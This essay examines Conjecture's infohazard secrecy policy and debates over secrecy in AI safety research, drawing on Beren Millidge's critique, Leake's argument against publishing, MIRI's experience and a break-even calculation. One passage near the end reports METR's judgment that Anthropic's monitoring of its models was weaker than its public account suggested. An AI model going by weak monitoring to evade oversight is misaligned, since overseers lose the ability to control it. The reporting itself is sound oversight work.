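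A nondisclosure agreement is a contract, so the rules may well bind the employees who sign one, but nothing in the published policy binds the company in the same way. Conjecture could try to sue a former employee for revealing a secret, but an employee would probably have no legal means of making Conjecture consult outside reviewers or keep a finding out of its products. Staff and outsiders have to rely on the threat of public shame, which works only if someone finds out that the company broke its own rules.

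The commenter Omega suggested a "springing governance" structure, in which voting control would pass to an independent board once the company's valuation crossed a threshold, while the owners kept their financial stake. Omega was not convinced that this would make the company more robust. A board with voting control could at least replace a chief executive who ignored the policy, but it would need to see the secret projects to know whether he was ignoring it. Conjecture would have to give at least one board member the same access as the coordinator.

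## Did the policy work, and is secrecy of this kind worth its cost?

Outsiders could not see Conjecture's secret projects, so the main evidence on how the policy worked comes from the company itself. In a November 2022 retrospective on its first eight months, published about four months after the rules, Conjecture reported that it knew of only one other organisation that had set up a similar policy, and that one privately. It also reported that other companies were still releasing more capable models "with no signs of slowing down". In April 2023, Orthogonal, another alignment research organisation, linked to the policy.

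Conjecture did not say whether there had been any leaks or delays. It had good reason to be vague about its secrets, since it did not want outsiders to know even how many there were. But it could have said how long a typical decision took, or whether staff found the rules workable, without revealing anything about them. The policy's benefits would have been harder to report, because nobody can observe the progress other laboratories would have made if they had known Conjecture's secrets.

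Conjecture said it thought most of its research had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It blamed months spent polishing work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, rather than secrecy. It promised to publish faster, including "sometimes even stupid" things, except for infohazards. Conversations with interpretability researchers had persuaded the company that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of useful knowledge. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, strongly agreed in a comment on Conjecture's retrospective. Nanda added that a company is well placed to share partial results, because academics who do so risk losing credit for the finished work.

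Some of Conjecture's published work influenced other researchers. The company was an early user of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of them active at once. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), former Conjecture researcher Beren Millidge counts helping to "start the SAE boom" among the achievements of the 2020s. A strict reading of the policy might have kept this work secret, since a better understanding of networks could conceivably help someone improve them, but in practice the rules left room for useful work to be published.

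### A plan that outsiders could not assess

Conjecture was much less open about Cognitive Emulation, its main research plan of 2023, which aimed to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in recognisably human ways. The company withheld details under its infohazard policy. Commenters asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan, but the anonymous critics who examined Conjecture that June said the company had not answered these requests.

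The critics thought the plan looked extremely difficult but couldn't judge it properly without the details. They also complained that Conjecture published too many rough findings. Outsiders could therefore read many small results without seeing the plan that was supposed to use them.

Some secrecy was defensible here. A method for making AI reason reliably in human ways would probably also make it more useful, and other companies could copy it. But the commenters had asked for strategic assumptions as well as methods, and knowing how much time Conjecture thought it had, for example, probably wouldn't help anyone train a network faster. The critics suggested sharing any hazardous parts with a small group of trusted researchers. Conjecture's own rules required something similar before a private project could become public.

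Secrecy also made Conjecture's record harder to interpret. One commenter on the critique thought only a few of the company's posts had reached the quality they expected, but could not tell whether to blame the restrictive rules, the usual troubles of a start-up or the difficulty of the research.

### What became of Conjecture

In March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. It is unclear whether anyone still applies the policy or who now decides what happens to the secrets.

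Much of the sensitive knowledge had probably left Conjecture before then, because many of the interpretability researchers departed after the company turned to Cognitive Emulation. The policy keeps former project members on a list, but someone has to maintain the list and answer their questions. A former employee who wants to publish an old finding in 2026 needs to know whom to ask.

### The case against secrecy by default

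In August 2023 Beren published an essay against the overuse of infohazard rules in AI safety. Beren accepted the case for secrecy when entering the field but turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. The essay does not name Conjecture, and its examples may come from elsewhere.

Beren's main objection is that people who keep an idea secret never find out whether it is any good. They don't hear from critics, and they often don't test the idea either, because experiments are tedious and colleagues may disapprove of capabilities work. They may not even search the literature, since checking an idea's novelty seems pointless if they don't intend to pursue it. Several times, people told Beren that they had an extremely hazardous idea, but others had published it years earlier, with mixed results.

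An idea may also be missing from the literature because it failed. Researchers rarely publish negative results, so several doctoral students may have already tried it without success. Someone who keeps such an idea secret will go on believing that dangerous discoveries are easy to make.

Status makes this worse, because claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look both clever and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Beren compares this to a financial market in which it is "impossible to short an infohazard", so infohazards stay overvalued. Conjecture had told its staff that access to secrets was no sign of rank, but that doesn't address the status people can gain from producing secrets.

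Beren also worried that leaders could deliberately abuse secrecy. A leader can justify a strange decision by claiming that the reasons are too dangerous to share, or use secrecy to stop employees from telling each other about bad behaviour. As Conjecture's coordinator, Leahy could have abused his veto over new project members in this way, but there is no evidence that he did.

Some of the essay's other points apply to any company with silos. Employees lose the chance to work through a problem by explaining it to a colleague, and they may reasonably wonder why the company hired people it doesn't trust. Beren had seen people discourage the sharing of published papers, which leaves safety researchers less informed than everyone else. Conjecture's rules did not go that far, but they treated the company's interest in a published technique as a secret.

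### One finding under two sets of rules

Beren would call a finding infohazardous only if strong experimental evidence showed that it met four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers don't already know about it.
4. It helps only capabilities and has no use for safety.

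In the earlier example, a researcher notices that part of a network stops changing early in training, which might let engineers save computing time.

| Stage | Conjecture's rules | Beren's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| She notices the effect | Presume it is hazardous and tell only the project lead or coordinator | Not an infohazard, because nobody has tested it |
| Tests show no saving | The team can make it public | Not an infohazard |
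| Tests on a large model show a big saving, and nobody has published the trick | Keep it secret | Still not an infohazard if it also helps safety research |

Conjecture's rules are a hindrance in the first row because they stop the researcher from asking a colleague who might be able to name the paper that describes the effect. Beren's conditions give the wrong result in the last row. The finding came from interpretability work and reveals something about how networks learn, so it fails the fourth condition however much computing time it saves. That can't be quite what Beren intended, because the essay begins by advising against sharing a new technique that makes training 100 times faster.

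The conditions also don't cover new ideas, because nobody can have strong evidence about an idea on the day they think of it. If they publish it before testing it, the evidence will arrive too late. A better rule would combine the two approaches. The researcher would keep the idea within the company for a few weeks, free to discuss it with any colleague, while someone tested it and searched the literature. The team would then publish it unless it met the first three conditions, in which case they would have to weigh its value for safety against the risk.

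### How much can one idea matter?

Beren also thinks secrecy rests on a mistaken picture of science, in which a few geniuses solve everything. Progress in most fields comes from many people, including newcomers, building on each other's work. If physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities, Einstein, then a patent clerk, could not have contributed. A small circle of trusted researchers would also exclude newcomers, and would soon be overloaded with requests to judge secrets.

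When a reader shared the essay on LessWrong, one commenter replied that ideas matter more here than people do. The commenter argued that most scientific work applies a few compact ideas, and that a small group may well find one of them. Another gave the example of Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s when, in the commenter's view, nobody else was close to its central results. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, knew that other groups were working on the problem and feared that one of them would solve it first.

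A sceptic asked which practical task would have been delayed by at least five years without Shannon. The sceptic and a defender of Shannon argued at length about error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. The defender pointed out that people had been sending messages down noisy telegraph lines for a century before Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented the first efficient code in 1950. The sceptic thought such codes became practical only with digital computers, and that another engineer would soon have found one.

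A secret lasts longest when nobody else has noticed the problem it solves. All five examples on Conjecture's list concern faster training, which every large laboratory was already working on because it saves money. The list therefore mostly covers discoveries that others are likely to make soon. A new way of thinking about intelligence might stay secret for much longer, but staff would find it harder to recognise as dangerous.

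Another commenter made a related objection to Beren's second condition. If AGI requires a new approach, early versions of it will perform worse than existing systems, just as the first rockets performed worse than aeroplanes. A crucial part of the approach might not do anything impressive by itself. This is a weakness in the condition, but it also means that an outsider who read about the part would have little reason to use it. The commenter acknowledged something similar, noting that people constantly propose new approaches and nobody listens unless the speaker is prominent or unusually persuasive.

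The same commenter thought that safety researchers could lose little by waiting. If capabilities researchers are going to publish an idea before AGI arrives anyway, a safety researcher can work on something else until they do. If the idea is wrong, the researcher loses nothing by leaving it alone. When others will soon find an idea, the choice of whether to publish it matters less, because waiting sacrifices little and delays AGI only slightly. People more often use the same premise to argue for publishing.

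A third commenter proposed asking whether silence would delay capabilities by more months than the secrecy procedures cost alignment. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a company does a tenth of all alignment research and loses a tenth of its time to secrecy. The field then loses 1% of its progress, or 0.12 months a year. If releasing a major trick would bring AGI six months closer, the rules break even when the company has a yearly chance *p* of finding and keeping such a trick, where

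6*p* = 0.12, so *p* = 2%.

If the trick would bring AGI only one month closer, the company needs a 12% chance. These thresholds are low enough that secrecy could be worthwhile even if nearly all of the secrets were worthless. But the calculation leaves out what outsiders would have done with the withheld research, which is the loss that worries Beren most. If the field lost another 4% of its progress this way, the thresholds would be five times higher, at 10% and 60%.

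### Should safety researchers publish anything?

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) went much further than Conjecture. It argued that basically all ideas about AI could be dangerous and that only trusted alignment researchers should discuss them, in private. Leake reasoned that alignment has to succeed before anyone builds superintelligence, so ideas should be judged by whether they help alignment more than capabilities. Leake thought they almost never do, because far more people work on capabilities, with far more resources.

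Leake applied the argument to known ideas too, writing that if a ship has 85% sailed, people should not help it to 87%. When asked where researchers should share their work privately, Leake admitted that no system for this existed and suggested that they keep their ideas to themselves, or stop thinking about AI if they found that too hard.

Leake and Beren agree that capabilities researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers. Leake infers that any published idea will help the larger group more, while Beren infers that the smaller group must share more freely to catch up. Which of them is right depends on the idea, so a single rule will be wrong for some ideas. A faster training method is useful to everyone who trains models, whereas a test for deception in AI systems is mainly useful to people who worry about deception.

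Several people who replied to Leake thought the danger was much smaller. One wrote that it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and harder still to persuade anyone to use it. Researchers hear far too many ideas to try them all, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work. This supports both Beren's view that untested ideas rarely need protection and Conjecture's decision to hide which published techniques it used.

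### Working under secrecy at MIRI

The most detailed first-hand account of the drawbacks of secrecy comes from another organisation, MIRI, which made most of its research private in 2018. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, Kwa describes a year on a small team there. Nate Soares, the team's mentor, kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to insights about capabilities. He also thought the team could do good work without those ideas if its members were good at research.

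The team could share its own ideas freely but needed permission to share Soares's. Since its purpose was to learn to think as Soares did, its members often couldn't tell whose idea was whose. Before sharing an insight, they would have needed a long conversation about where it came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. Conjecture avoided part of this problem by labelling whole projects, though an employee who moves from a secret project to a public one still takes ideas along.

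Secrecy may also have kept the project going for too long. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them sooner. Kwa concluded that the team should have worked in the open until it began to produce impressive results, then gone private. Conjecture's default was to start in secret and open up later. Kwa's approach suits a team that is unlikely to make a sudden breakthrough, but it is risky if a single experiment can reveal something important.

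Kwa also blamed the poor results on inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and difficulty communicating with him. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and said the project had taught him more than any other period of his life. He agreed that it had failed to solve any part of alignment, and thought that communication problems had roughly halved its speed. It is unclear from their accounts how much of the failure was due to secrecy, but they show that a research group can spend months on ideas that an outsider could have criticised within hours.

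### Secrecy at larger laboratories

Secrecy has also become a question of national policy. The essay *Situational Awareness* treated algorithmic secrets and model weights as AI's most valuable assets and argued that a country could gain a lasting advantage by securing them. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) concludes that things turned out differently, though its author expects many readers to disagree. Conjecture wanted to slow AI down rather than win a race, but either strategy fails if rivals discover the same methods independently.

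Large laboratories also make safety claims about their own models, and outside reviewers have begun to check some of those claims. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This access allowed an outsider to correct the company's account without publishing the withheld examples, although METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

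Conjecture could have arranged a similar review of Cognitive Emulation. Two or three researchers could have read the plan in confidence and published their opinion of it, so that funders and job applicants didn't have to rely on the company's word. Beren's warning that trusted reviewers would be overloaded applies more to everyday findings. A company has only a few major research plans, and reviewers can spend weeks on each, but a researcher with an everyday finding needs an answer within days.
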